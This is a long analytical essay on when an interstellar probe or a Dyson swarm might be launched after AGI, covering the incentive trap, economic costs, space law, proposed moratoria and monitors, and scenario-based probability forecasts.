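Someone with a tested probe and a finished launcher might still delay the launch, because a faster probe could be a few years away and the launch energy could be used to build more industry instead. The delay could last months or centuries, depending mostly on how quickly probe speeds and industrial output are rising.

### When a later craft overtakes an earlier one

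In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them have already settled it. Andrew Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used the term "incentive trap" for the problem that travellers who expect faster ships later have a reason not to leave. He also showed that this reason eventually disappears.

Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, six light-years away, which would take 12,000 years to reach at 150 km/s. If speeds doubled every century, travellers could wait 690 years and then make the trip in 100, according to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives Kennedy's best plan as waiting about 635 years and travelling for 145, which would get them there about ten years earlier.

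The rule behind these numbers takes two lines. Let τ be the length of the trip for a craft that leaves today, and suppose speeds grow at a constant rate g. A craft that leaves after t years arrives after

T = t + τ × e^(−gt)

This total is smallest where its slope is zero:

1 − g × τ × e^(−gt) = 0

The trip takes τ × e^(−gt) years for a craft leaving at time t, so a craft arrives earliest if it leaves when the trip takes 1/g years. If speeds grow by 1% a year, that is when the trip takes 100 years. While the trip still takes 200 years, waiting another year shortens it by two years, so the craft arrives sooner by waiting. Once the trip takes less than 100 years, each further year of waiting shortens it by less than a year and delays arrival. At 10% growth, the time to leave is when the trip takes ten years.

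The distance to the star doesn't affect how long the best trip takes, but it determines the speed needed. Reaching Proxima Centauri in 100 years takes 4.2% of light speed, and reaching it in ten takes 42%. If today's best craft could reach 1% of light speed, the best wait before launching would be about 144 years if speeds grew 1% a year and 37 years if they grew 10% (own calculation). In this example, faster progress shortens the best wait.

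The rule fails near light speed, because a craft at more than half the speed of light can't double its speed. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, instead assumed that the energy of successive craft grows, at a rate taken from history. Top speeds rose about 17,000-fold between an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1, or 4.72% a year. At that rate, waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once the trip time has fallen to about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, the best launch speed is 19.6% of light speed, close to the 20% proposed by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-scale sails with lasers. Craft bound for more distant stars should leave later. The best launch to Sirius comes 13 years after 20% becomes available, at 36%, and the best launch to 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away, comes after 25 years, at 57%.

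The growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that the speeds of craft leaving the Earth have hardly risen since the 1960s. They also thought Heller should have dated Voyager 1's speed to its launch in the 1970s, not to 2015. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue. If it did, craft would not reach 20% of light speed until 2191, about 150 years after Starshot's planned launch.

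Waiting also helps only if someone is improving the technology in the meantime. One reader of Centauri Dreams spent a year running a computation in 1982 that a $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. But the reader added that if everyone had put off buying computers, the sales that paid for faster ones would have collapsed. Interstellar engines have even fewer customers than early computers did, so if a civilisation never launches anything, its engines may not improve.

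### When speeds rise quickly and then stop

Kennedy thought it unlikely that a sudden leap in travel technology would ever justify waiting, but AGI followed by an industrial explosion could produce such a leap. Speeds might rise from Voyager 1's 17 km/s to a large fraction of light speed within years, then stop rising because they had reached a physical limit.

Sandberg (2018) works out several such limits in *Space races*. A faster craft needs far more fuel to brake, and it hits dust harder. At 87% of light speed, even the thin gas between the stars would heat the front of a craft with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, some 34 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth.

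The table shows how a limit changes the best wait before launching to Proxima. It assumes that a craft could reach 10% of light speed today, that the energy available for each launch doubles every year, and that the craft's weight stays the same (own calculation).

| Highest speed anyone can reach | Best wait | Trip | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | none | 42 years | 42 |
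| 20% | 2 years | 21 years | 23 |
| 50% | 5 years | 8.5 years | 13 |
| Light speed itself | 7 years | 5.6 years | 12 |

If ships can't exceed 20% or 50% of light speed, the best plan is to leave as soon as they can reach that limit. If there is no such limit, it is best to leave once they can reach about 76% of light speed, because going faster saves little time on such a short trip. If energy doubled every four weeks, the five-year wait would shrink to under five months. So the incentive trap could delay a launch by centuries under the steady growth Kennedy assumes, but probably by only a few years after an industrial explosion.

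This holds for nearby stars. A delay is worthwhile, as Sandberg points out, if it is shorter than the travel time it saves:

delay < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where L is the distance, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the delay. Raising the speed from 50% to 51% of light speed saves two months on the way to Proxima, 2,900 years on the way to the far edge of the Milky Way, and 39 million years on the way to a galaxy a billion light-years off, ignoring the expansion of the universe (own calculation). Anyone aiming for distant galaxies can afford a great deal of extra research first. They needn't be idle while they do it. Sandberg finds that even a civilisation without competitors should settle nearby systems early and use their resources to launch faster probes at remote targets.

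Nobody will know for certain that speeds have stopped rising, but a wrong guess may do little harm. The wait calculation finds the best time for a single departure, and its result matters most when the travellers are people who would mind being overtaken. If a faster craft overtakes an uncrewed flyby probe, the loss is the price of the first craft. Kennedy suggested that a civilisation able to make several launches could spread out their arrivals.

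### What a launch costs at home

The energy and material for a launch could instead go into factories that make more factories. If industry doubles every year, permanently taking 1% of its machines out of use sets growth back by about five days, while taking half of them sets it back by a year. At that growth rate, waiting a few years also greatly reduces the share of output a launch needs. A probe that would use a whole year's output today would use less than 1% of a year's output seven years later. At 2% growth, the same fall would take more than 230 years (own calculation).

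How small a share of the economy a launch must take before it happens depends on how much people care about space. The physicist Marc Millis measured the share of US energy use that goes to spaceflight (Centauri Dreams, 2010). It peaked at 1.3 millionths in 1985 and averaged about half a millionth between 1981 and 2007. Today's energy output would have to double about seven times before a full year of it could send a 500-tonne craft at half the speed of light. If spaceflight got only its 1985 share, output would have to double about 20 more times. Those extra doublings would take 18 months at one every four weeks, 20 years at one a year, and nearly 700 years at 2% growth (own calculation). This could be the largest economic delay, and it comes more from indifference than from any judgement about returns.

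Indifference would matter much less for the lightest flyby. At the 1985 share, the United States would take about three years to supply the 11 gigawatt-hours of laser light needed to accelerate a 10-gram sail to 8.5% of light speed, even if the laser wasted nine-tenths of its electricity (own calculation). The expensive parts are the laser and its optics, which must be built before the first sail can leave.

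An investor would be harder to persuade. If a probe travelled to Proxima at 10% of light speed, news from the star would reach home almost 47 years after launch. To match an investment that grows 2% a year, the probe would have to return 2.5 times its cost, rising to 85 times at 10% a year and about 100 trillion times at one doubling a year (own calculation). People who stay behind have little use for metals and energy at another star, so most of what they get back is information. Kennedy (2013) adds that only the first to arrive can be sure of any return.

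An early probe might not even be the best way to gather information. One reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that by the time a tiny flyby craft reached Proxima's planet, telescopes might take better pictures of the planet than the craft could. Others have suggested using the Sun's gravity as a lens, with a telescope about 550 AU from the Sun. A craft at 1% of light speed would get there in under a year (own calculation), so a civilisation that could launch to Proxima could probably build such a telescope first.

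### Would fast minds rather stay home?

The forum essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* takes the argument about returns much further. An artificial mind that thought a million times faster than a human would experience a year every thirty seconds. To it, light would seem to move at about the speed of a jetliner, and a 42-year voyage would feel like 42 million years. The essay's main objection, however, is that resources spent on a starship could improve chips instead, which would increase the civilisation's intelligence far sooner than anything it could gain from another star. Each improvement in computing makes the voyage look worse by comparison, so the essay concludes that growth leads inwards rather than to other stars, and that this may never change.

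If computing kept improving at that pace, the argument would be strong. But computers need energy, and the supply at home would stop growing once a civilisation captured the Sun's full output, 44 doublings from today. Chips could keep improving after that, though one commenter noted that physics also limits how much data fits into a given space. Once growth at home slows, waiting a few decades for another star's worth of energy becomes much more worthwhile. The argument therefore supports delaying launch for about as long as the rapid growth lasts, but gives little reason to stay home forever.

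Other commenters questioned whether fast minds would be impatient at all. How much a mind discounts the future might depend on how long it expects to last, not on how quickly it thinks. Another commenter wrote that a mind bored of watching a bullet cross a room could go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

The essay also predicts that fast minds would split into many separate cultures, because messages between them would seem to take ages, and that strong world governments would be unlikely. This undermines its conclusion, because even if most minds would rather stay home, a first launch needs only one exception with enough energy and no treaty or ban in its way. One commenter would be very surprised if, with 126 billion acres on Earth and a different culture on each, not a single one ever left.

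### Who would launch anyway

Armstrong and Sandberg make the same point about any civilisation that captures a large part of its star's light. They name several groups that might want to expand for their own reasons, including religious movements, space enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, and utilitarians who want to spread as much value as possible. As total energy grows, each group comes closer to being able to carry out the project alone. A group that controlled a billionth of the Sun's output would have 19,000 times the power humanity uses today (own calculation). The argument assumes that small groups own some of the new energy and are free to use it as they like. If a single government or AI controlled all the launchers, it alone would decide whether to expand.

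These motives imply very different launch dates. People who want to survive a disaster at home, such as a nearby supernova, care about when a settlement is running, so the wait calculation applies to them almost directly. They should launch once waiting for better technology would no longer lead to an earlier arrival. They also have to wait for probes that can build a settlement, since a flyby would not protect them.

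Those who value distant resources for their own sake can wait much longer to launch. About 760 million galaxies are within reach at 80% of light speed, and 4.1 billion at 99%. Each year of delay puts at most about one galaxy out of reach (own calculation). A group that wanted as many galaxies as possible should be willing to spend a thousand years learning to go faster, provided it survived and nobody else got there first.

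Groups fleeing a government or a dominant AI would want to leave as early as they could, but they would face the incentive trap, because faster craft that left later could overtake them. A craft travelling at 10% of light speed would take 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. Pursuers who left ten years later at 50% would arrive 210 years after the first craft's departure (own calculation). Armstrong and Sandberg describe escapes at speeds so high that nobody could ever catch up. To escape this way, a group would have to wait until craft could travel near the maximum possible speed, and by then the authorities may have closed the launchers or sent probes of their own. Armstrong and Sandberg think a dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere to stop such escapes, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. The dominant group's launch date would then depend on when the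 first escape became possible.

Fear of rivals is the motive most likely to bring a launch forward. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would be content to leave the universe empty, but expand because they can't trust others to leave it empty too. Expansion would take so few of their resources that even a small risk of losing out would justify it. Within one civilisation, though, fear of rivals doesn't always lead to an early launch. Sandberg argues that if rivals can see one another's preparations, those with more resources have little reason to go early, because they can wait for mature technology and then send faster probes. The weaker side would lose that contest, so its best chance is to launch early and in secret. Competitors might also accept probes that are quite likely to fail. The first craft to leave for another star could therefore be slow and poorly tested, sent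 by a group that expected to lose if it waited.

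## Laws, treaties and politics that could delay a launch

No treaty forbids an interstellar launch, and a builder could probably satisfy today's licensing rules within a year or two. A longer delay would require new rules, and people have already proposed several.

### What the law requires now

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space, so a launch is lawful unless another rule prohibits it.

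Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming any part of space or any celestial body by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. The treaty doesn't define a celestial body, so the ban presumably covers planets around other stars. It denies legal title to whoever arrives first but doesn't stop anyone from going. How the ban applies to companies is disputed. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan all let private firms own material they extract in space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty.

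Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. This would be difficult at Proxima Centauri, where a signal from Earth and its reply would take eight and a half years. A strict reading might require a supervisor on board.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges countries to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, publishes voluntary guidelines on how to do this, but it wrote them for missions within the solar system. A flyby would raise no difficulty, but a probe that covered a moon with factories might well count as contamination, though nobody on Earth could inspect the damage for years. Enforcement is weak even on the Moon. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed there carrying thousands of microscopic animals called tardigrades, and the American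 foundation that had added them hadn't told the regulators.

Article IX also lets countries request consultations when someone else's project might interfere with theirs. A 100-gigawatt laser could blind or destroy satellites, so other governments would certainly request them, but they could not veto the project.

The closest thing to a ban on interstellar probes is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions in space and so rules out ships propelled by nuclear bombs. It is unclear whether the treaty would also rule out a ship like Daedalus, which was designed to ignite 250 small fuel pellets a second.

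### Getting a licence

A private company launching from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has 180 days to decide once it accepts an application. The FAA can block a payload that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. The company also needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio. A launch carrying nuclear material needs a further safety review, and the riskiest federal missions need the president's approval.

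These rules cover the rocket better than the voyage. If a rocket put a light sail into orbit and a laser then pushed it towards Proxima, the FAA's licence would arguably end before the interstellar part began. No American agency has had clear authority over new kinds of space activities, such as mining. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for approving them, with the aim of speeding up approval. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, wrote that the "rules of the road" had fallen behind the rapid growth in orbit, where regulators have far more experience than with star probes.

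A company that disliked the American rules could look for a country with looser ones. A government that launched its own probe would not need an FAA licence.

Licensing can also fail to stop a launch. In 2017 the FCC refused to authorise four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because it feared that others couldn't track them. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The FCC fined the company $900,000, but the satellites stayed in orbit. A fine would be an even weaker remedy for a probe that had left the solar system.

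### Limits that expire or wait for a trigger

MacAskill wants to postpone both large-scale mining in space and settlement, so that nobody commits civilisation to one path before it has considered the alternatives. His suggestions in Forethought's essay range from bans on using certain kinds or amounts of space resources, to a requirement for multilateral approval, to informal norms. Some of these limits could be temporary, and others could be agreements that take effect only when an intelligence explosion has begun or when the space economy has reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

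The 1% trigger could go off sooner than he intends. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at about $600 billion in 2024, already around half a percent of world output (own calculation). Most of that is satellite navigation, television and other services for people on the ground. To detect an industrial explosion, the trigger would need to measure something else, such as the energy that machines use beyond Earth orbit.

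MacAskill's most specific idea for interstellar travel is to add a clause to any new space law or treaty. The clause could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow such travel only when inspectors have verified that its purpose is scientific. He thinks someone could get it adopted without much resistance, because hardly anyone with influence expects it to matter in the next 10 to 30 years. The scientific version would allow flybys, but it would be hard to apply to a replicating probe, which has to mine and build even if its purpose is scientific.

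He also wants major new laws to expire unless legislators renew them. The limit might be 20 years, or a fixed amount of computing done by machines, since AIs may do many years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms made it easier for countries that distrusted American leadership to join.

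In a story on the website of What We Owe the Future, MacAskill's 2022 book, the world reaches an agreement before anyone settles another planet. It will leave alone any galaxy with even a 1% chance of developing advanced life and divide the rest equally among all twelve billion people. A long period of discussion follows. No treaty or statute yet provides for such a pause before settlement.

### A monitor on every probe

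Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent monitor. Light takes millions of years to travel between galaxies, so nobody could punish a distant settlement in time, and enforcement would have to go with the settlers. The monitor would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would let probes leave only if they carried a copy of it, and it would stop settlers from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or running experiments that could destroy the universe, if physics permits any.

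Forethought acknowledges that using monitors "might entail delaying" launches until people have settled the monitors' design and rules. It adds that it might be best to wait until technology is close to its limits, because only then would anyone know which dangers the monitors must guard against.

Neither wait has a known length, but the required reliability gives some idea of the difficulty. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. If each of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars had one monitor, keeping the expected total to 0.01 failures would allow each monitor a one-in-ten-trillion chance of failing. Showing this by the zero-failure rule would require testing about 30 trillion monitors (own calculation). The evidence would instead have to be a mathematical proof, and nobody yet knows how to apply one to an AI's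 judgement. If governments enforced this standard strictly, the first settlement probe would have to wait for a breakthrough that might take a few years or never come.

The proposal would delay some launches much less than others. Forethought notes that very slow probes, and probes that can't replicate, pose no threat. A gram-scale flyby could therefore leave without a monitor. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal if no one could guarantee that the monitors would enforce only a few narrow rules, because a flawed monitor would be very hard to remove.

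One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* preferred learning from practice to relying on reflection. The reader suggested increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and repeating, rather than handing out shares of the universe at once. By the reader's count, it would take about seven steps before everyone had their share of a Dyson swarm. Seven tenfold steps are about 23 doublings, which would take 23 years at one doubling a year, and a five-year review after each step would add 35 years. With four-week doublings, growth would take less than two years, but the reviews would still take 35 (own calculation).

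### Holding back superintelligence

A delay could also begin much earlier, if governments slow the development of AI itself. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

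Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries track each other's chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as good as the top human experts, and spend years using those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Alexander thinks that once the two countries can trust AIs to guard against war and cheating, waiting until 2100 would be acceptable if the AIs advised it.

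Plan A changes the calendar date more than the interval after AGI. If Cotra's one to two years are counted from superintelligence, her spacecraft would exist in 2041 or 2042 instead of 2031 or 2032. That would be six or seven years after expert-level AI in about 2035 (own calculation).

Industrial capacity would hardly delay a launch in this scenario, because the economy would still grow quickly despite the slowdown. According to a footnote in *AI 2040*, world output would grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. If energy supply grew at the same rate, humanity would have about 4,000 terawatts by 2040, nearly twice the power needed to send a 500-tonne craft at half the speed of light within a year (own calculation). Such a launch would still need a design, a launcher and permission.

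The AI Futures Project moved most of its material on space to an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it worried that details of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In the project's scenario, after 2040 superintelligences help governments plan humanity's future among the stars, but Astral Codex Ten's summary gives no date for a first departure.

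The supplement is mostly about who would own what. People would receive claims on distant resources and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period, and one plan reserves 10% for people who have behaved altruistically. The commenter UmamiCuboid put each person's share at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two-fifths of a galaxy if 4.1 billion galaxies are within reach (own calculation). According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement also suggests releasing 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. That would leave most galaxies unclaimed for a very long time, but it wouldn't delay the first launch, because the first 10% would be available from the start.

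*Contra AI 2040* objects that sellable claims would turn today's wealth into permanent ownership of the cosmos. It suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years for now. Even a probe travelling at light speed would take 1,000 years to reach the edge of that region, so this proposal would not delay early launches either. Others doubt that the question will arise, because they expect superintelligence to end property rights. *On owning galaxies* covers this dispute.

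The summary of a Kokotajlo interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. At those odds, a ten-year delay would push back the expected launch date by six months to two years (own calculation). The most likely outcome, though, is no delay from this source, with a small chance of a delay of a decade or much more.

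### How long agreements take

Any rule that required international agreement before a launch would take time to negotiate. The table gives some precedents, with times measured from the start of serious talks.

| Agreement | Time until it took effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), dividing new lands between Spain and Portugal | 15 months to signature | other European powers ignored it |
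| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 3 years | in force, with territorial claims frozen |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 16 months | in force |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | 12 years | the United States, Russia and China never joined |
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | 21 years | in force, but the United States never joined |
| START I (1991), on nuclear arsenals | 12 years | ran its 15-year term |
| New START (2010), its successor | 2 years | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
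| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 2 years | the United States left in 2018 |

In the quick agreements on Antarctica and space, governments mostly gave up things they weren't yet doing. Negotiations over who would profit from the Moon or the deep seabed took far longer, and the countries best placed to profit stayed out. This suggests that governments could agree to ban interstellar launches faster than they could agree on how to divide up the galaxies.

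The Treaty of Tordesillas was unusually quick, with Spain and Portugal dividing enormous wealth in just over a year. *Carving up the future* uses it to warn that whoever holds power when AI takes off may settle the terms for dividing up space just as hastily. Two leading powers can agree quickly if they leave everyone else out, but then the others have no reason to comply.

Negotiations delay a launch only if they are still under way when the probe is ready. The table shows the delay in years if they begin at AGI and everyone waits for them to finish. The three negotiation lengths match those of the Antarctic Treaty, START I and the Law of the Sea (own calculation).

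| Probe ready | 3 years of talks | 12 years | 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years after AGI | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| 15 years after AGI | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 years after AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Politics therefore matters most to the fastest forecasts. If a probe took 30 years to build, negotiations would add little delay unless governments started them late.

### Could a moratorium hold?

The closest precedent for an agreed pause on launches is the nuclear testing moratorium, which lasted less than three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 after preparing in secret, and the United States followed two weeks later.

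Arms agreements with inspections have done better, but Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the Iran deal as reasons to expect that even Plan A would fall apart if it lasted fifty years. He wants its work finished within a decade or two. The Antarctic mining ban is more encouraging because it took effect in 1998 and is still in force, though the ice makes mining so expensive that countries have given up very little by complying.

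How long a launch ban lasts depends heavily on how many groups could break it. Suppose each capable group has an independent 1% chance of breaking it each year. With two capable governments, the ban has an even chance of surviving 34 years. With 20 capable groups, that falls to three and a half years, and with 200 it falls to four months (own calculation). Real groups would watch and deter one another, so their chances of breaking the ban would not be independent. Even so, a moratorium is easiest to keep while only governments can launch, because fewer groups could break it, and it gets harder to keep as energy becomes abundant.

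A small craft would be easier to launch in secret than a large one. Launching 500 tonnes at half the speed of light would need far more power than the world now produces, so nobody could hide it in today's economy. In a solar system whose industry used a billionth of the Sun's output, the same launch would take about 0.6% of the power in use, roughly the Netherlands' share of the world's energy use today. A month's output from one 300-megawatt power station, if stored, would be enough to launch a 125-gram replicator at 12% of light speed (own calculation).

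The launcher would be harder to hide than its power supply. A coilgun would have to be more than 600,000 km long (own calculation), well over the distance to the Moon, even if the tiny craft could withstand 100,000 times Earth's gravity. Inspectors should therefore look for large optics and long tracks. Plan A would help them, because it confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor. A builder might still escape notice for a while. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a country expanding its existing space assets "slowly and stealthily" until it is too far ahead to catch.

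One launch would not necessarily defeat the rule. A flyby would leave nothing behind. If someone launched a replicating probe towards Proxima at 50% of light speed, pursuers who could reach 60% could leave up to 17 months later and still arrive first. At equal speeds, a monitor that left a year late would arrive a year late. By then, a colony whose factories doubled every six months would have grown fourfold, while one that doubled every four weeks would have grown 8,000-fold (own calculation). Freitas's design takes 500 years to build its first factory, so pursuers could arrive decades late and still take control.

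A ban on interstellar launches is more likely to survive a violation if its enforcers keep a fast probe ready to launch. But that probe would need the launcher and much of the technology the ban is meant to restrict, and rivals would have trouble telling an enforcer's launcher from a violator's. Forethought thinks sending monitors after the first probes would be imprudent, since a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower them.

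Plan A addresses broken promises partly by making progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy data centres the other had built under it. Governments could put a similar kill switch on a launcher, but it would not stop a probe that had already left.

### Rivalry could bring the launch forward

Competition between countries might instead speed up a launch. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing, and Americans landed eight years later. At its peak in 1966, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending, about ten times its share in recent years. *The Future Is Stellar* (Arneri, 2024) presents asteroid mining partly as a way for the United States to keep its dominance in space, and American policy is already very permissive towards private space mining.

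Rivalry between governments could bring a launch much closer, because indifference is a major source of delay. A government that gave 1% of its energy to the project, instead of the tiny share that Americans gave to spaceflight in 1985, could launch a heavy craft 13 energy doublings sooner, or 13 years sooner at one doubling a year (own calculation). Rivals would also be tempted to waive environmental reviews and cut testing. Any party to the Outer Space Treaty can withdraw on one year's notice.

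MacAskill thinks cooperation is easier than this suggests, because countries can watch each other and respond over many rounds, and leaders already in power have little to gain from a world that changes beyond recognition in a few years. He thinks a government should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large prize to an 80% chance of all of it.

Even if cooperation fails, a race within the solar system would not necessarily lead countries to launch interstellar probes. A country struggling to keep up with a rival would want energy for factories and weapons at home, and a probe that reports back after decades would help with neither. *3 stages of competition* describes countries so absorbed by survival that they have nothing to spare for space. Rivalry would speed up construction of the mines, power stations and launchers that an interstellar probe needs, but it would bring forward the probe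 itself only if leaders came to see distant stars as part of the contest.

A ban announced in advance could prompt earlier launches. Before the nuclear test moratorium began in November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through their remaining tests, and they set off more than 100 explosions that year, more than in any year before. If governments set a date after which nobody could launch to another star, groups that might have waited for a better probe would have a reason to send whatever they had.

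## Combining the estimates into a forecast

Combining the parts means deciding which steps can run at the same time. AIs can design a probe while robots build power plants, engineers can start life tests as soon as they have a prototype, and governments can negotiate throughout. The interval from AGI to a launch is therefore roughly

interval = the longer of research and industry + remaining testing + remaining political and economic delay

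"Remaining" means whatever is still unfinished when the earlier steps end.

One long test can set the schedule of a whole project. NASA is developing an electric thruster that has to pass a 3.5-year life test. According to the US Government Accountability Office's yearly review, *NASA* (2026), the project is 4.1 years behind its original schedule, partly because the test started late. The test can't be sped up, but officials hope to recover some of the time by relaxing the requirement, moving the thruster to a spacecraft that would run it for fewer hours.

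### A first self-replicating probe

The three cases below take their ranges from the earlier sections on research, industry, launch needs, testing and politics. In each case, developing the probe would take a century of ordinary research, and AI makes thinking a hundred times faster. The probe travels at 12% of light speed, its launcher is 10% efficient, and the launch uses no more than 1% of a year's energy output. Once the launcher exists, engineers need a year to test whether a craft can brake (own calculation).

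| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that is experiments | 10%, ten times faster | 20%, twice as fast | 50%, no faster |
| Research time | 1.9 years | 10.8 years | 50.5 years |
| Robots can replace workers | 1 year after AGI | 3 years | 10 years |
| Seed, and craft that carries it | 10 t, 40 t | 100 t, 400 t | 500 t, 50,000 t |
| Doublings of energy output | 5.4 | 8.8 | 15.7 |
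| Pace of doubling | three in 4.9 years, then one every six months | four years, two years, then one a year | seven years, then one every 2.9 years |
| Industry time, including robots | 7.1 years | 15.8 years | 59.6 years |
| Life tests | 1.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Negotiations | none | 12 years, from the end of design | 21 years, from the end of testing |
| **Launch after AGI** | **8 years** | **23 years** | **92 years** |

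In the middle case, the design is ready after 10.8 years and industry after 15.8. The life tests end in year 20.8, adding five years, and the negotiations end in year 22.8, adding two more. In the slow case, permission comes last and adds its full 21 years.

The slow case is optimistic in assuming that moving into space takes no extra time. Solar power on land runs out after about eight doublings, so nearly half of the growth in this case has to happen in space.

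### A Dyson swarm at 1% of the Sun's output

For a swarm, the formula needs another term for growth in space. This growth can't overlap with research, because mining on Mercury can't start until the machines exist. The research should be easier than for a probe, because Earth can supply chips and other difficult parts, so the table assumes half as much research.

In all three cases, mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, the surface stays at or below 1,000 K, and machines on the surface produce as much waste heat as useful work. Testing overlaps with building the first factory (own calculation).

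| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research time | 1 year | 5.4 years | 25 years |
| Robots can replace workers | 1 year after AGI | 3 years | 10 years |
| Building and landing the first factory | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Negotiations | none | 12 years, from AGI | 21 years, once the factory is ready |
| Collector weight per square metre | 39 g | 39 g | 3.92 kg |
| Time to turn rock into working collectors | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
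| Growth from first mining to 1% | 6.5 years | 21 years | 276 years |
| **Swarm at 1% after AGI** | **9.5 years** | **33 years** | **337 years** |

The lighter collectors weigh about as much per square metre as kitchen foil. The forecast allows for negotiations because governments would want a say in a swarm's effect on the climate. A swarm spread evenly inside the Earth's orbit would block about 1% of our sunlight, cooling the planet by roughly 0.6°C before climate feedbacks (own calculation).

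The two projects can also help each other. In the fast case, collectors near Mercury would supply enough energy for the probe by about year five, two years before industry on Earth could (own calculation). In the other two cases, the swarm's power would arrive too late to help the probe.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table gives the result in years after AGI when a single input of the middle case changes to its fast or slow value (own calculation). "Industry" covers everything from robots to launch energy in the case of the probe, and robots plus the first factory in the case of the swarm.

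| Input changed | Probe (23), fast value | Probe, slow value | Swarm (33), fast value | Swarm, slow value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 17 | 63 | 33 | 51 |
| Industry | 23 | 61 | 33 | 46 |
| Life tests | 23 | 31 | – | – |
| Negotiations | 21 | 42 | 31 | 52 |
| Collector weight | – | – | 33 | 263 |
| Time per cycle | – | – | 18.5 | 50 |

If one input turns out worse than estimated, it can delay the probe by decades, but if one turns out better, it brings the launch forward by at most six years, because the launch then has to wait for something else. In the middle case, industry could finish six years late without delaying the probe, while every extra year of research delays it by a year. A launch within ten years of AGI would therefore require nearly everything to go quickly.

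In Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, making energy free raises the fastest growth rate of an automated economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. That shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half (own calculation).

Collector weight affects the swarm more than all other factors combined. In a talk, *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called it conservative to assume that a planet must be taken apart, and daring to rely on super-materials that would make this unnecessary. That is fair as a claim about materials. But heavy collectors require launching a hundred times more rock from a planet that can shed heat only at a limited rate, so the conservative design leads to a later forecast date.

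### From cases to probabilities

To turn the three cases into a probability distribution, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each case, the probability that none of them ever happens, and the probability that someone begins expanding once they can.

Negotiation time has to be subtracted from each case first. Otherwise it would be counted twice, once as a delay and once as a reason why nobody has launched. Without it, the probe becomes feasible after 8, 21 or 71 years, depending on the case, and the swarm after 9.5, 31 or 316 years.

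Suppose the fast case has a 15% chance, the middle case 35% and the slow case 30%. The remaining 20% covers worlds where the technology never works or full automation never comes. These weights, and the chances in the table that someone acts, are guesses (own calculation), which readers can replace with their own.

| | Within 10 years of AGI | 50 years | 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe feasible | 15% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
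| Someone has launched, if feasible | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Probe launched** | **3%** | **25%** | **60%** | **72%** |
| Swarm feasible | 15% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Someone has built it, if feasible | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **1% swarm built** | **1.5%** | **15%** | **25%** | **56%** |

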